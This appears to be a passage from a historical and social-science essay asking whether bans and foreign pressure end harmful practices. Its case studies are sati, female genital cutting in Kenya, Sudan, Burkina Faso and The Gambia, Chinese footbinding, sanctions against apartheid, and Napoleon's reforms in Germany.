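The reformers needed a government that had police and was willing to act against sati, and an Indian government might have served as well as the British one. Bentinck had heard, but had not checked, that both the last Maratha Peshwa and the state of Tanjore forbade the practice. In Bengal the only such government was the East India Company, which had used its police to supervise the burnings for sixteen years.

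Judging by Jessore, Rammohun's quiet method might have saved nearly as many widows as the ban did. But it would have depended on each new magistrate and left no statute. In 1987 the Indian parliament copied the opening lines of Bentinck's regulation into the preamble of its own law.

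## Do bans or community-led campaigns do more to end female genital cutting?

Bengal's police could suppress sati partly because few families practiced it. Female genital cutting is far more common. In The Gambia, 73 percent of women and girls aged 15 to 49 have undergone it, according to UNICEF figures in AFP's *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban* (2025). Strictly enforcing a ban there would mean prosecuting a large share of families.

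The World Health Organization defines female genital cutting as any procedure that removes or injures a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Clitoridectomy removes part or all of the clitoris, often with the inner labia. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter also removes tissue from the outer labia and closes the wound, leaving a small opening for urine and menstrual blood. Cutting has no health benefits and can cause bleeding, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Women usually arrange and perform the cutting, generally because they want the best for their daughters.

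More than 230 million living girls and women have undergone genital cutting, and another 4.5 million girls were at risk in 2026, according to UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026). The total rose by 30 million between 2016 and 2024, but it can rise even as the practice becomes less common if the population grows fast enough. Global Issues' *Over 230 million women and girls subjected to female genital mutilation* (2024) reports that the decline would have to be 27 times faster to meet the United Nations' target of ending the practice by 2030.

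### British rule in Kenya and Sudan

In the 1920s, Protestant missionaries in central Kenya campaigned against clitoridectomy among the Kikuyu. Pedersen (1991) describes a 1926 colonial law on the practice as a dead letter, with the government concerned and the Kikuyu compliant only in theory. In 1929, some missions ended this arrangement by refusing communion to Christians who would not renounce the practice. Their refusal set off the largest popular protest the British had yet faced among the Kikuyu.

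The missions could pressure families because they controlled the churches and schools. Thousands of Kikuyu Christians responded by leaving and founding their own, so the missions lost much of their leverage. Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, used the attempts to ban cutting to rally the Kikuyu as a nation. Defending the practice itself became a patriotic cause, which made this closer to backlash than the Brazilians' hatred of the British navy.

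Kenya's second ban came from an African body, the Njuri Ncheke, an officially recognized council of male leaders in the district of Meru, which unanimously prohibited clitoridectomy in April 1956. Britain was then fighting the Mau Mau uprising, and the central government kept its distance from such a risky measure. After the ban, girls bought razor blades in local shops, went into the forest and cut themselves. People called them *ngaitana*, "I will circumcise myself". According to Notches' *Mau Mau Anti Colonialism and Female Genital Mutilation* (2014), African courts charged 2,500 people between 1956 and 1958 and punished them with fines in cattle, prison or hard labor.

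*Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)* (Thomas, 1996) quotes a song that girls sang while doing this labor, in which "those of the razor blade" tell "those of the iron-wedge knife" to stand aside and not abuse them. The girls had also given up the ceremonies that used to go with cutting, so the ban changed the custom without stopping it.

The Meru ban was formally an internal reform, but its local authorship did little to win compliance because the people it affected saw its authors as part of colonial rule. The girls who defied the ban were defying chiefs whom the colonial government had appointed, and a council of men was regulating a practice that women had always run.

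Sudan's British-run government outlawed infibulation in 1946. This too provoked protests, and the law did not end the practice. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) cites research from the 1980s showing that where cutting was customary in Sudan, 99 percent of women had undergone it and 83 percent were infibulated. Some women had also begun to have themselves sewn up again after each birth. Only 2 percent of women over 64 reported this, compared with 54 percent of those aged 25 to 34. The new custom started among educated women in the towns, so they probably adopted it for status rather than in reaction to the law.

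### Why one family cannot stop alone

Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, thinks that bans and health education fail because they don't address parents' main motive. Where men expect to marry cut women, an uncut daughter may stay single. Mackie calls this a convention, a practice that each person follows because everyone else does. Driving on the left was also a convention in Sweden, which ended it in 1967 by moving every driver to the right at the same hour. When a religious party in Pakistan told only the pious to drive on the right, accidents forced it to withdraw the order within two weeks.

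Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set out a simple version of the theory in order to test it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village has 100 families. A successful marriage is worth 10 to a family, and cutting costs it 2 in the daughter's suffering and medical bills. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If *p* is the share of families who cut, the average payoffs are

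cutting: 10*p* − 2

not cutting: 10(1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical village of 100 families, each family gets a payoff of 8 if everyone cuts and 10 if no one does, but a family that stops alone gets nothing. Cutting and stopping give equal payoffs when 60 families cut and 40 have stopped. If only 30 families stop together, they get 3 each while those who still cut get 5, so the families who stopped have reason to go back. If 45 stop, they get 4.5 each while the others get 3.5, so the others have reason to stop too. The village should therefore end up with either everyone cutting or no one cutting.

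Education can lower the number of families that must stop cutting together. If campaigners persuade the village that cutting does a family 4 units of harm instead of 2, the balance point moves to 70 percent, and a little over 30 families are enough. But until that many act together, persuasion may have no visible effect. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure progress by what people think, even if nobody has stopped yet.

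Mackie proposes that parents pledge not to cut their daughters and not to let their sons marry cut women. The second promise provides the daughters with husbands. Because children of pledging families can marry each other instead of meeting partners at random, a fairly small group can keep the pledge if it offers them enough choice of spouses.

A survey of Somali university students in 1980 suggests that some people were caught in this kind of trap. Sixty percent of the women thought cutting should be abolished, yet 66 percent planned to have it done to their own daughters. The survey covered only 70 women and 40 men, all unusually well educated.

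### How footbinding ended

Mackie took the idea of the pledge from China, where mothers had bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. Starting when a girl was six to eight, they bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped. Perhaps one girl in ten died. In 1835 footbinding affected 50 to 80 percent of women, depending on the area, and parents usually said they did it to secure a proper marriage for their daughters.

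The Manchus, who had conquered China in the seventeenth century, banned footbinding in 1665 with intimidating penalties, but the ban failed completely. An 1847 edict also failed. These rulers had a government and courts, which the later reformers lacked.

In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against footbinding for their Chinese converts, borrowing its pledge from American temperance campaigners. Western women started the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895 to reach the non-Christian elite, and two years later Chinese reformers founded their own society, which eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners explained the harm in Chinese terms and told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and thought less of China for it. By 1908 leading Chinese opinion had turned against the custom, and a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society. The new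 republic banned footbinding in 1912, and in many places the ban worked.

In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. (Mackie gives these as figures for the whole population, but they must refer to successive groups of girls, since older women could not get their natural feet back.)

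Foreigners contributed the pledge against footbinding and caused much embarrassment about the practice, which was more painful because China had been losing wars. But this was influence rather than external coercion, because they did not threaten China over footbinding. The Manchu ban came closest to external coercion.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the societies did much to end footbinding outside the cities. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against it. In her account, girls with bound feet could earn their keep by spinning and weaving at home, and the custom declined when factory goods undercut their work. Mackie answers that villagers could have copied the elite without meeting a campaigner. He also argues that economic change does not explain why footbinding disappeared for good while other customs affecting women changed unevenly.

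Gates's evidence seriously weakens the claim that pledges ended footbinding across China. Mackie's most striking figures come from a rural area, and his theory predicts a rapid collapse whatever triggers it. Pledges probably mattered most among educated urban families, who had the most to gain from looking modern.

### Village pledges in Senegal

In 1996 Mackie suggested trying the Chinese method in Africa. Two years later he learned that villagers in Senegal, none of whom had heard of his theory, had already invented it. Women in Malicounda who had taken classes with Tostan, which runs village education programs, had persuaded their community to publicly renounce cutting. In a later chapter Mackie reports that the pledge succeeded there and that nearby villages drew up their own after periods of discussion.

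Villagers arrived at the same solution independently, which gives the theory some support. Aid agencies adopted the approach widely. Their staff spend months or years persuading families, and when they think enough have agreed, they hold a festival where those families declare that they will stop cutting. The agencies hope everyone else will then see that uncut girls can find husbands.

The number of villages that publicly declare an end to cutting is a poor measure of how many girls escape it. Families that have made a public promise to stop have a reason to hide any later cutting. The villages that agree to a declaration may also be those where support for cutting was already weak. To measure a campaign's effect, researchers would have to compare girls in villages that had one with girls in similar villages that did not, using evidence other than the parents' word.

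### The test in Gezira

Efferson and colleagues found such a way to check in the Sudanese state of Gezira, though they used it to test the theory, not a program. Families there usually have a girl cut by the summer before she starts school at six. They put henna on her feet for the occasion and at almost no other time in her early childhood, and traces remain on her toenails for weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all those entering school in 45 communities. Doctors doing the usual medical examination also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

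If cutting were a simple convention, rates should have been near zero in some communities and near 100 percent in the others. Only one community had a rate of 100 percent, and rates in the rest were spread smoothly between the extremes. Families who cut their daughters lived in the same communities as families who did not.

A village could still contain two separate circles of intermarrying families, each with its own convention. To check for this, the researchers gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect drawings of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words. Two conventions should have produced one cluster of scores favoring cut girls and another favoring uncut girls, but the scores formed a single cluster around the middle.

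These results rule out the simple model, in which all families have the same things to gain and lose. Marriage prospects may still matter. In every community, some families told the researchers they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice, and some said they would not.

A more realistic version of the theory might still hold. Suppose that in the invented village 20 families would never cut, 20 believe that religion requires it, and the other 60 care mainly about marriage. The village could then settle at either 80 or 20 percent cutting. If the number of committed families varied from village to village, these two levels would vary too, and the rates across 45 villages could form something like the smooth spread in Gezira. A public pledge would still work on the 60 families who care mainly about marriage, but not on the 20 who believe that religion requires cutting.

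Efferson and colleagues are more pessimistic about pledges. Vogt told the University of Zurich that public declarations may attract only families who were already inclined to stop. Other families may have private reasons for cutting, such as religion or ideas about femininity, that do not depend on what their neighbors do.

### Films about a family argument

If people in the same village already disagree about cutting, reformers do not have to present the case against it as a foreign idea. In *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) made four versions of a 90-minute film about love and intrigue in a large Sudanese family. One version left out cutting. The other three included about 27 minutes of relatives arguing over whether to cut their daughters. The arguments concerned values such as health and religion in one version, marriage prospects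 in another, and both in the third. These versions do not portray defenders of cutting as villains, and at the end the grandfather approves the family's decision to give it up.

The researchers ran two randomized experiments. In the first, according to Efferson, Vogt and Fehr's *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, 189 people in five communities took an implicit association test right after watching one of four versions of a film. Only 36 percent of those who saw the version without cutting had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 67 to 73 percent for the other three versions.

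The second experiment tested 7,729 people in 122 communities about a week after the showing. By then, only the film that combined values and marriage had a clear effect. That effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with more than half a standard deviation immediately after viewing. Most of the improvement came from people who were already less hostile to uncut girls.

The films show that a story set within the culture can shift opinion without provoking the kind of anger the Kenyan missions did. The effect was small after a week, though, and the researchers measured attitudes, not whether anyone decided against having a daughter cut. A long-running television series might do more, since viewers would hear the argument repeatedly, but it would have to persuade the people the films did not.

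### National bans

Burkina Faso banned cutting in 1996 as part of a long government campaign. Kudo compares it with neighboring Mali, which did not pass a ban. Among women born before the campaign began, the two countries have very similar cutting rates, so Mali is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Burkina Faso without the campaign. Cutting has since declined, although Kudo emphasizes how difficult it is to eradicate.

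Kudo suspects that the decline came from a change in what people want. Burkinabé people, even in the older generations, now dislike cutting much more than Malians do. Either the campaign changed the minds of older Burkinabé who had grown up with the practice, or they had always liked it less than Malians did, which would make Mali a worse comparison than it appears. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the publicity that came with it.

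The history of foot-binding in China supports the same conclusion. The Manchu ban of 1665 came when nearly everyone wanted bound feet for their daughters and achieved nothing, whereas the ban of 1912 followed a decade or more of changing opinion and helped. Bans seem to work best where many families already want to stop and can use the law as an excuse to their relatives. Where few want to stop, the state must either ignore its own law or punish a large part of the population.

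Families can also change the practice without giving it up. In *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, Young studies Somalia, where people are moving from an extremely invasive form of cutting to a milder one. Mackie had doubted in 1996 that this shift was happening there. In Young's model, a milder form can be a step toward abandoning the practice or become a new custom that is just as hard to change. The outcome depends on how severely neighbors penalize each choice and how much better off families feel after switching. The milder form is better for girls either way, but a government that endorsed it might make it permanent.

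### The dispute in The Gambia

The Gambia banned cutting in 2015, under President Yahya Jammeh. Offenders face up to three years in prison and fines of up to 50,000 dalasi, about $685, according to StopVAW's *The Gambia*. The first convictions came in 2023. In a 2025 study, the think tank ODI traced the drive to repeal the law to those convictions. Similarly, the Kikuyu had tolerated a law against cutting until someone tried to enforce it.

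In March 2024, 42 members of The Gambia's parliament voted to advance a bill to repeal the ban on female genital cutting. In July, parliament rejected it by 34 votes to 19. Touray (2026), in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, credits months of organizing by Gambian women's groups for the defeat. Touray is a campaigner herself, and some members may have voted in March only to let the debate continue, but such a large shift in four months is hard to explain without the campaign. The Kenyan missions had no comparable allies among Kikuyu women.

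The Gambia's ban has not made girls safe. allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut. By then, the ban's opponents were turning to the Supreme Court, arguing that it violates their constitutional rights to religious and cultural freedom. Hearings began that December.

One witness, a housewife called Mariama Njie, testified that cutting was part of her culture and religion. According to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2025), she said she had cut girls for more than 15 years and stopped when Jammeh outlawed it. Her testimony suggests that even a badly enforced ban can deter some cutters, though a witness is unlikely to admit in court that she continued.

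The government began its defense in July 2026. *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (Manneh, 2026) reports that the judges let the government use parliament's records of how the 2015 law was passed. They heard medical experts the next day. Cutting was still illegal in late August, when allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026) appeared. If the court strikes down the ban, women who gave up cutting only because of the law could legally start again.

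## Did sanctions end apartheid?

Apartheid was a system of laws that one government could repeal, whereas families decide separately whether to have their daughters cut. From 1948 South Africa's ruling National Party classified everyone by race, and a person's race determined where they could live, whom they could marry and what political rights they had. The system kept power with whites, who made up less than a quarter of the population. Outsiders tried to end it mainly through sanctions, which hurt more than condemnation but left the government free to refuse to change.

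### Thirty years of pressure

In 1959 Albert Luthuli, president of the African National Congress (ANC), the leading black nationalist movement, called for an international boycott of South Africa. The next year police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville, the government banned the ANC, and investors began taking money out of the country. Davis, a campaigner, recalls in *Squeezing Apartheid* (1993) that ten banks led by Chase Manhattan lent South Africa $40 million to help replace the money withdrawn. The UN General Assembly recommended a trade boycott in 1962, but Britain, France and the United States kept the Security Council from making economic sanctions binding.

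*The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports* (Evenett, 2002) and *Sanctions and the South African Economy* (Overseas Development Institute, 1986) record most of the main sanctions.

| Date | Measure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | UN arms embargo, binding from 1977 | South Africa made its own weapons and bought others on the black market |
| 1973 | Arab and African oil embargo | Iran kept selling until 1979, and other traders then sold at a premium |
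| 1970s | Commonwealth agreement against sporting contacts | Did not bind other countries |
| August 1985 | Foreign banks' refusal to renew loans | Mostly spared credit for trade |
| September 1986 | European Community ban on iron, steel and gold coins | Covered 5 percent of South African exports to the Community |
| October 1986 | US Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act | Covered a third of South African exports to the United States |

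The American law also banned new investment and most new loans, and Congress passed it over President Reagan's veto. Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* cites estimates that 350 to 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa in January 1984 and that only 136 remained by mid-1988. But many of those that left sold their assets cheaply to local white businesses and kept other commercial ties, as Conciliation Resources points out, so the factories usually stayed open.

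### The debt crisis of 1985

Foreign banks did more damage to South Africa than any government did. Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, shows that debt due within a year rose from 49 percent of the country's foreign debt in 1980 to 72 percent in 1985. Nervous lenders preferred short loans, and South African banks accepted them because interest rates at home were far higher, reaching 25 percent in 1984. The South African banks borrowed dollars for a few months, lent rand for much longer, and counted on renewing the foreign loans.

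Suppose a bank borrows $700,000 when the rand is worth 70 cents, and lends out the R1 million at 20 percent. If the rand falls to 35 cents, the bank owes R2 million, and a year's interest of R200,000 covers only a fifth of the increase. The bank can wait for the rand to recover as long as the foreign lender keeps renewing the loan. If the lender refuses, the bank has to find the dollars immediately.

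A revolt had been spreading through the black townships since September 1984, and on 20 July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in 36 districts. Eleven days later Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans, and other American banks followed. President P. W. Botha was supposed to announce major reforms in a speech on 15 August, but he mostly attacked foreign interference. The rand fell by 20 percent the next morning. By 27 August it was worth 35 cents and the government had suspended currency and share trading. On 2 September the government stopped repaying $10 billion of its short-term debt.

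A bank can cut off credit by letting a six-month loan run out, whereas a trade ban needs a law. Exporters facing a ban can look for other buyers, but few lenders wanted to take over loans that Chase had abandoned. To repay its debts, South Africa now had to export more than it imported. Whenever economic growth pushed up imports, the Reserve Bank had to raise interest rates to stop the boom.

Coulibaly estimates that output per worker from 1985 to 1993 averaged 9.5 percent less than it would have if earlier growth had continued. That figure also includes the effects of the trade bans, the unrest and the falling price of gold, so the banks caused only part of the loss.

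The creditors could have been much harsher. In 1987 they agreed to accept repayment of only about $1.5 billion of the frozen debt over three years, and Swiss and German banks quietly kept lending. A senior finance official said cutting off trade credit as well would have put the country "on a barter system overnight".

### The case that sanctions did little

Levy (1999) concludes in *Sanctions on South Africa* that sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid, because they did limited economic damage and the political change came long afterward.

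The trade figures support Levy's view of the economic damage. South Africa exported $18.2 billion of goods in 1985, and the American and European bans of 1986 covered about $1.3 billion, or 7 percent. Exports were about a third of the economy, so the bans would have cost about 2.3 percent of national income if South Africa had found no other buyers, but it found some. *South Africa and a close look at the sanctions against Apartheid* (van Roekel, 2016) uses a large database as a benchmark, in which the average cost was also 2.3 percent for failed sanctions, and 3.4 percent for sanctions that succeeded in changing a regime.

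Evenett compared South Africa's exports with those of 30 other middle-income countries, adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. The American law reduced US imports from South Africa by about a third, a larger fall than any other country's sanctions caused. Those imports had still not recovered by 1999, so South African exporters were still losing sales under a democratic government.

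The delay from 1986 to 1990 is weaker evidence against financial sanctions than against the trade bans, because South Africa's debt problem was getting worse. By July 1988 its reserves had fallen to $2.3 billion. It owed $1.7 billion in 1989 and $2.1 billion in 1990 on loans outside the freeze, and the agreement on the frozen debt was due to expire in June 1990. The government was therefore under more financial pressure when it legalized the ANC in February 1990 than the length of the delay would suggest.

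Levy gives more weight to the collapse of the communist bloc. So does F. W. de Klerk, the president who legalized the ANC, in *The road to 2 February 1990* (2020). His party had feared a communist takeover because most of the ANC's leaders also belonged to the South African Communist Party. After Cuban troops agreed to leave Angola in 1988 and the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, he thought the conditions for negotiating would never be so good again. He denies that sanctions or the ANC forced him to act.

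The Soviet collapse explains why the breakthrough came in 1990 better than it explains why the government was negotiating at all. Officials began talking secretly to Nelson Mandela, the ANC's imprisoned leader, in November 1985, two months after the debt freeze. De Klerk dates the acceptance of negotiations to 1987, and in *Five lessons we should never forget* he says the Soviet collapse accelerated a change his party was already committed to.

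De Klerk's denial about sanctions is also hard to take at face value, because a leader who gives in to foreign pressure has reason to deny it. Hamill, in *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)*, quotes him acknowledging twenty years later that sanctions had probably reduced growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Over five years, that would make the economy about 7 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. De Klerk also said that without reform the country's trade would have "ground to a halt". Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, writes that de Klerk confirmed to him that financial sanctions had the greatest effect, though Evans's own government had promoted them.

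### The case that sanctions mattered

Neta Crawford and Audie Klotz's *How Sanctions Work* (1999) looks beyond lost trade to what South Africa spent evading the embargoes. Van Roekel, citing the book, reports that weapons' share of the country's research spending rose from under 15 percent in the 1960s to 32 percent by 1989. Getting oil cost even more. Botha told parliament in 1986 that South Africa had paid R22 billion above the normal price over about a decade, or roughly a tenth of its export earnings. He said that at times the country had only enough oil for a week.

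The arms embargo may also have influenced the war in Angola. Hamill says that by 1986–87 South Africa was suffering more casualties and its aging air force was struggling against Soviet-supplied MiGs, which made the government reconsider the war. De Klerk describes the fighting of 1987 as a decisive South African victory. Both could be true, since the army could have won while suffering losses that the government did not want to repeat.

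Klotz (1996), in *Norms and sanctions*, argues that a shared rule against racial discrimination helps explain both why countries adopted sanctions and how South Africa responded, and that analysts who look only at material costs miss its role. Levy similarly concedes that the main effect of sanctions was probably psychological, and that nobody can rule them out as a cause because they came before the change.

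The content of the reforms is stronger evidence. The American law called for the release of political prisoners, free political activity, a timetable for repealing apartheid laws and negotiations with all groups. De Klerk's speech of 2 February 1990 nearly met those demands. A year later the European Community promised to lift its sanctions once parliament repealed three central apartheid laws, and parliament repealed them in June 1991. De Klerk would probably have adopted some of these reforms anyway, since the ANC wanted them too, but his government clearly knew what other countries were asking for.

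On his release in 1990, Mandela said that lifting sanctions would "run the risk of aborting the process". He had a practical reason to say so, because sanctions strengthened his side in the negotiations, but he continued to credit them after apartheid ended.

### Revolt, unions and white opinion

In a companion article, Hamill puts internal resistance first. A new constitution in 1984 gave the Coloured (mixed-race) and Indian minorities their own chambers of parliament but left out the black majority, which set off the longest uprising in the country's history. The United Democratic Front, formed in 1983, brought together hundreds of local groups. Black trade unions, which had gained legal rights a few years earlier, supported the protests with strikes. The security forces could suppress the revolt but not restore stability. The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that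 ended apartheid* calls the result a stalemate that hurt both sides.

Repression also became harder to justify to Afrikaners, the mostly Dutch-descended whites who were the National Party's base. By 1989 many in their universities and churches and in the Broederbond, an influential secret society, had concluded that apartheid could not work. Botha still resisted talks with the banned ANC on equal terms. He had a stroke in January 1989 and resigned as party leader. De Klerk, whom most observers took for a conservative, replaced him.

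White business leaders wavered in their support for reform. After the debt crisis they publicly urged Botha to legalize black organizations and talk to them, but several groups retreated from their reform proposals after he imposed a wider state of emergency in 1986. By 1988 a confidential report for a chamber of commerce warned that only political change would prevent further sanctions. The governor of the Reserve Bank said in 1989 that the economy could not grow by more than 2 percent a year if capital kept leaving. Planners had calculated that it needed to grow by 4.5 to 5 percent to provide enough jobs, so the lack of foreign money also made the townships harder to pacify.

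### Why the revolt and the sanctions are hard to separate

The revolt provoked a state of emergency, and eleven days later Chase Manhattan stopped lending. Hirsch thinks the banks mainly feared losing their money. The Overseas Development Institute disagrees, pointing out that South Africa's debt payments were manageable. Hirsch's explanation seems better, since a bank can worry about a country's future while the country is still paying. But Hirsch adds that politics helps explain why American banks left first. They faced the strongest campaigns from churches and students, and 85 percent of their loans were short-term, compared with 31 percent of German loans.

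Some investors would have left even without those campaigns. German companies were already withdrawing before the sanctions movement revived in late 1984, and the movement was weak in Germany. Their withdrawal was a market reaction to the revolt, not an attempt to end apartheid, so it was not external coercion.

Campaigners then tried to use the banks' caution to press for reform. In December 1985 Desmond Tutu and two other South African church leaders asked creditors not to reschedule the debt unless the government made fundamental reforms. The banks said reforms would have to satisfy Western public opinion. The government lifted its partial state of emergency shortly before it reached terms with the banks in March 1986, and soon afterward declared a much broader one. The concession seems to have been meant to impress foreigners, like Brazil's 1831 law banning slave imports.

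Tutu's appeal fits the boomerang pattern of seeking help abroad, but ideas had also come into South Africa from abroad. Stevens (2016), in *The External Struggle against Apartheid*, describes how the British priest Trevor Huddleston privately proposed UN sanctions while the ANC was still focused on domestic campaigns. Supporters later disagreed about how boycotts would work. Stevens's dissertation, *Boycotts and Sanctions against South Africa*, finds that some hoped sports boycotts would change white attitudes, while others wanted to weaken the state so that guerrillas could overthrow it.

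### Did sanctions encourage protesters or rally whites?

Sanctions might have encouraged protesters by showing that the world was on their side. *Sanctions and Nonviolent Protest Mobilization* (Schovenberg, 2023) tested this with a dataset that groups campaigns into broad size bands. The campaign of 1952–61, which had no support from sanctions, never reached 100,000 participants. The later campaign had between 100,000 and 499,999 in 1984, at least half a million from 1990 and over a million from 1992. The number of newspaper items in one archive that mentioned sanctions rose from 286 in 1984 to 928 in 1986, so protesters could easily have known about the sanctions.

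The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The campaign was already large before the main sanctions, and it moved into a higher size category only when the ANC became legal. Schovenberg also acknowledges that large protests may have caused the sanctions.

Polls of black South Africans had conflicting results. Surveys in 1984 found 75 percent against disinvestment and sanctions, while one in September 1985, which Schovenberg attributes to the union federation COSATU, found 49 percent in favor of conditional disinvestment and another 24 percent in favor of total sanctions. Advocating sanctions was a crime, so some people may have hidden their support. Others had good reason to worry about their jobs. By one estimate, a boycott of a fifth of the country's exports would put 433,000 people out of work, 343,000 of them not white.

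Opponents expected sanctions to unite whites behind the government, a risk that *Sanctioning South Africa* raised in 1989. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* argued that sanctions had already set back the campaign against apartheid. White voters did move to the right in May 1987, seven months after the American law, but they might have done so anyway after more than two years of revolt.

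If there was a backlash, it did not last. In March 1992 de Klerk asked white voters whether to continue negotiating, and they backed him almost everywhere except the northern Transvaal. By then the United States had lifted its main sanctions and the Olympic committee had lifted its ban, so a no vote risked bringing them back. But many yes voters had little hope for reform and were more afraid of a hard-line government, so the result does not show that sanctions had persuaded them.

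### What would have happened without sanctions?

The best available comparison for the crisis of 1985 is the one that followed the Sharpeville massacre in 1960. Both times, the government answered protest with repression and investors fled. After Sharpeville, foreign banks lent the government money, the economy boomed, and apartheid lasted another thirty years. After 1985 no such loans came, and within five years the government had legalized the ANC. This suggests that access to foreign capital mattered a great deal, but the comparison can't show exactly how much, because the revolt of the 1980s was larger and a low gold price and high inflation had made the country a poor investment.

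The evidence is good enough to conclude that trade bans alone would not have ended apartheid. They covered too little of the economy, and Western governments refused to impose serious ones until the revolt made refusal embarrassing. Even without sanctions, apartheid is unlikely to have lasted indefinitely, because the government had no way to win the consent of the black majority.

Nobody can say when apartheid would have ended without sanctions. Hamill thinks they brought the end forward, and the debt figures make that plausible, but if Botha had stayed healthy, he might have held out for years under the same sanctions. The Soviet collapse also came at nearly the same time as the worst of the financial pressure, and no comparison separates their effects.

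It is easier to judge whether the reform needed continued pressure. The United States, Japan and the European Community had lifted nearly all their economic sanctions by April 1992, two years before the first election in which all adults could vote, but the negotiations continued. After 1994, nobody could lawfully have restored apartheid without the votes of the people it had excluded.

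## Did the institutions Napoleon imposed on Germany and Italy have lasting effects?

Revolutionary France, and then Napoleon, replaced whole governments, whereas sanctions left South Africa's government in office. Between 1792 and 1815 France conquered large parts of Germany and Italy, rewrote their laws and then lost all the territory it had taken. Historians can therefore see what became of the reforms once France could no longer enforce them. Economists have also tried to measure whether the reforms made these places richer.

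### What the French changed

Before the conquest, a German's rights depended largely on birth. Nobles and clergy often paid no tax, had their own courts and could tax the peasants under their control. Lords east of the Elbe River still had serfs, while most peasants farther west paid their lords in cash. In the towns, guilds decided who could practice a trade and often kept out new machines. When the merchant Jan Brügelmann tried to open a mechanized spinning mill in the Wupper valley in 1782, the local merchants' association and the weavers' guild stopped him, and he had to build it in another Rhineland town (Edwards 2021, *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*).

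France controlled the Rhineland, on its eastern border, by 1795. Over the next three years it abolished the guilds and the lords' rights there, and it later introduced its civil code, which made everyone equal before the law. In 1807 Napoleon created the Kingdom of Westphalia for his brother Jérôme, intending it as a model for Germany.

In other places he bargained with the nobility. Lecce and Ogliari (2019) report in *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity* that he let lords in the Duchy of Berg keep their land dues despite peasant protests. The civil code could even protect lords by allowing them to present feudal rights as ordinary private property, according to Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) in *The French revolution and German industrialization*.

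Economists treat the conquest as a natural experiment because the French did not choose territories for their economic prospects. They wanted to create a buffer against Austria and Prussia and extend France to its "natural frontiers", such as the Rhine. They attacked privilege to break the power of nobles and clergy, and nobody in the 1790s could have known where heavy industry would grow fifty years later. But the French started with the land nearest to them, and western Germany already differed from the rest of Germany in ways that could have affected its growth.

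### French rule and German towns

The best-known study is by Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*. It covers 19 German territories, 13 of them west of the Elbe. The main comparison uses those 13, because serfdom made the east too different. Eight of them had been under French rule, for between 3 and 19 years. There are no good income figures for the period, so the study measures prosperity by urbanization, the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. It uses six dates between 1700 and 1900. In simplified form, the model is

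urbanization of territory *j* in year *t* = *D*ₜ + *T*ⱼ + *α*ₜ × (years of French rule in *j*).

*D*ₜ captures whatever affected all the territories in that year, and *T*ⱼ captures permanent differences between them. *α*ₜ shows how much more a territory had urbanized since 1700 for each year the French ruled it. For 1900 the estimate is 0.634 percentage points, so a territory with 19 years of French rule would be 19 × 0.634 ≈ 12 points more urban than it would have been without it.

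The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.408, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.4. A joint test of the estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 gives p = 0.053, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 5 percent of the time if French rule had no effect. But these calculations are designed for samples of many more than 13 territories. When Acemoglu and colleagues used a method better suited to small samples, the p-value for 1900 alone rose from 0.146 to 0.285. When Edwards applied a similar method to the joint test, the p-value rose to 0.667. His range for 1900 is −1.73 to 2.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 41 for a territory with 19 years of French rule.

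The earlier trend is also a problem. The estimates for 1750 and 1800 are −0.491 and −0.247, so the territories France later ruled were falling behind in the early eighteenth century but had begun to catch up before the reforms could have had much effect. They gained more ground between 1750 and 1800 than in the next fifty years.

Most of the gain came after 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it came late because open trades and equal laws mattered most once there were factories to build. That is plausible, but any other cause that arrived with the factories could also explain a late gain.

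### Prussia's reforms after its defeat

Some territories reformed without French rule. After losing a war to Napoleon in 1806, Prussia gave up about half its land and agreed to reparations equal to a third of the crown's revenues. Prussians had been debating the end of serfdom since the late eighteenth century, and in October 1807 the government formally abolished it. In 1810 and 1811 it took away the guilds' power to decide who could practice a trade.

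Historians call the Prussian reforms defensive modernization. The ministers wanted to match the efficiency of the French state and make Prussia a great power again. They were not obeying French orders, so the reforms were not coerced in Nozick's sense. But the reforms were not entirely voluntary either, because without the defeat the debate over serfdom might have continued for many more years.

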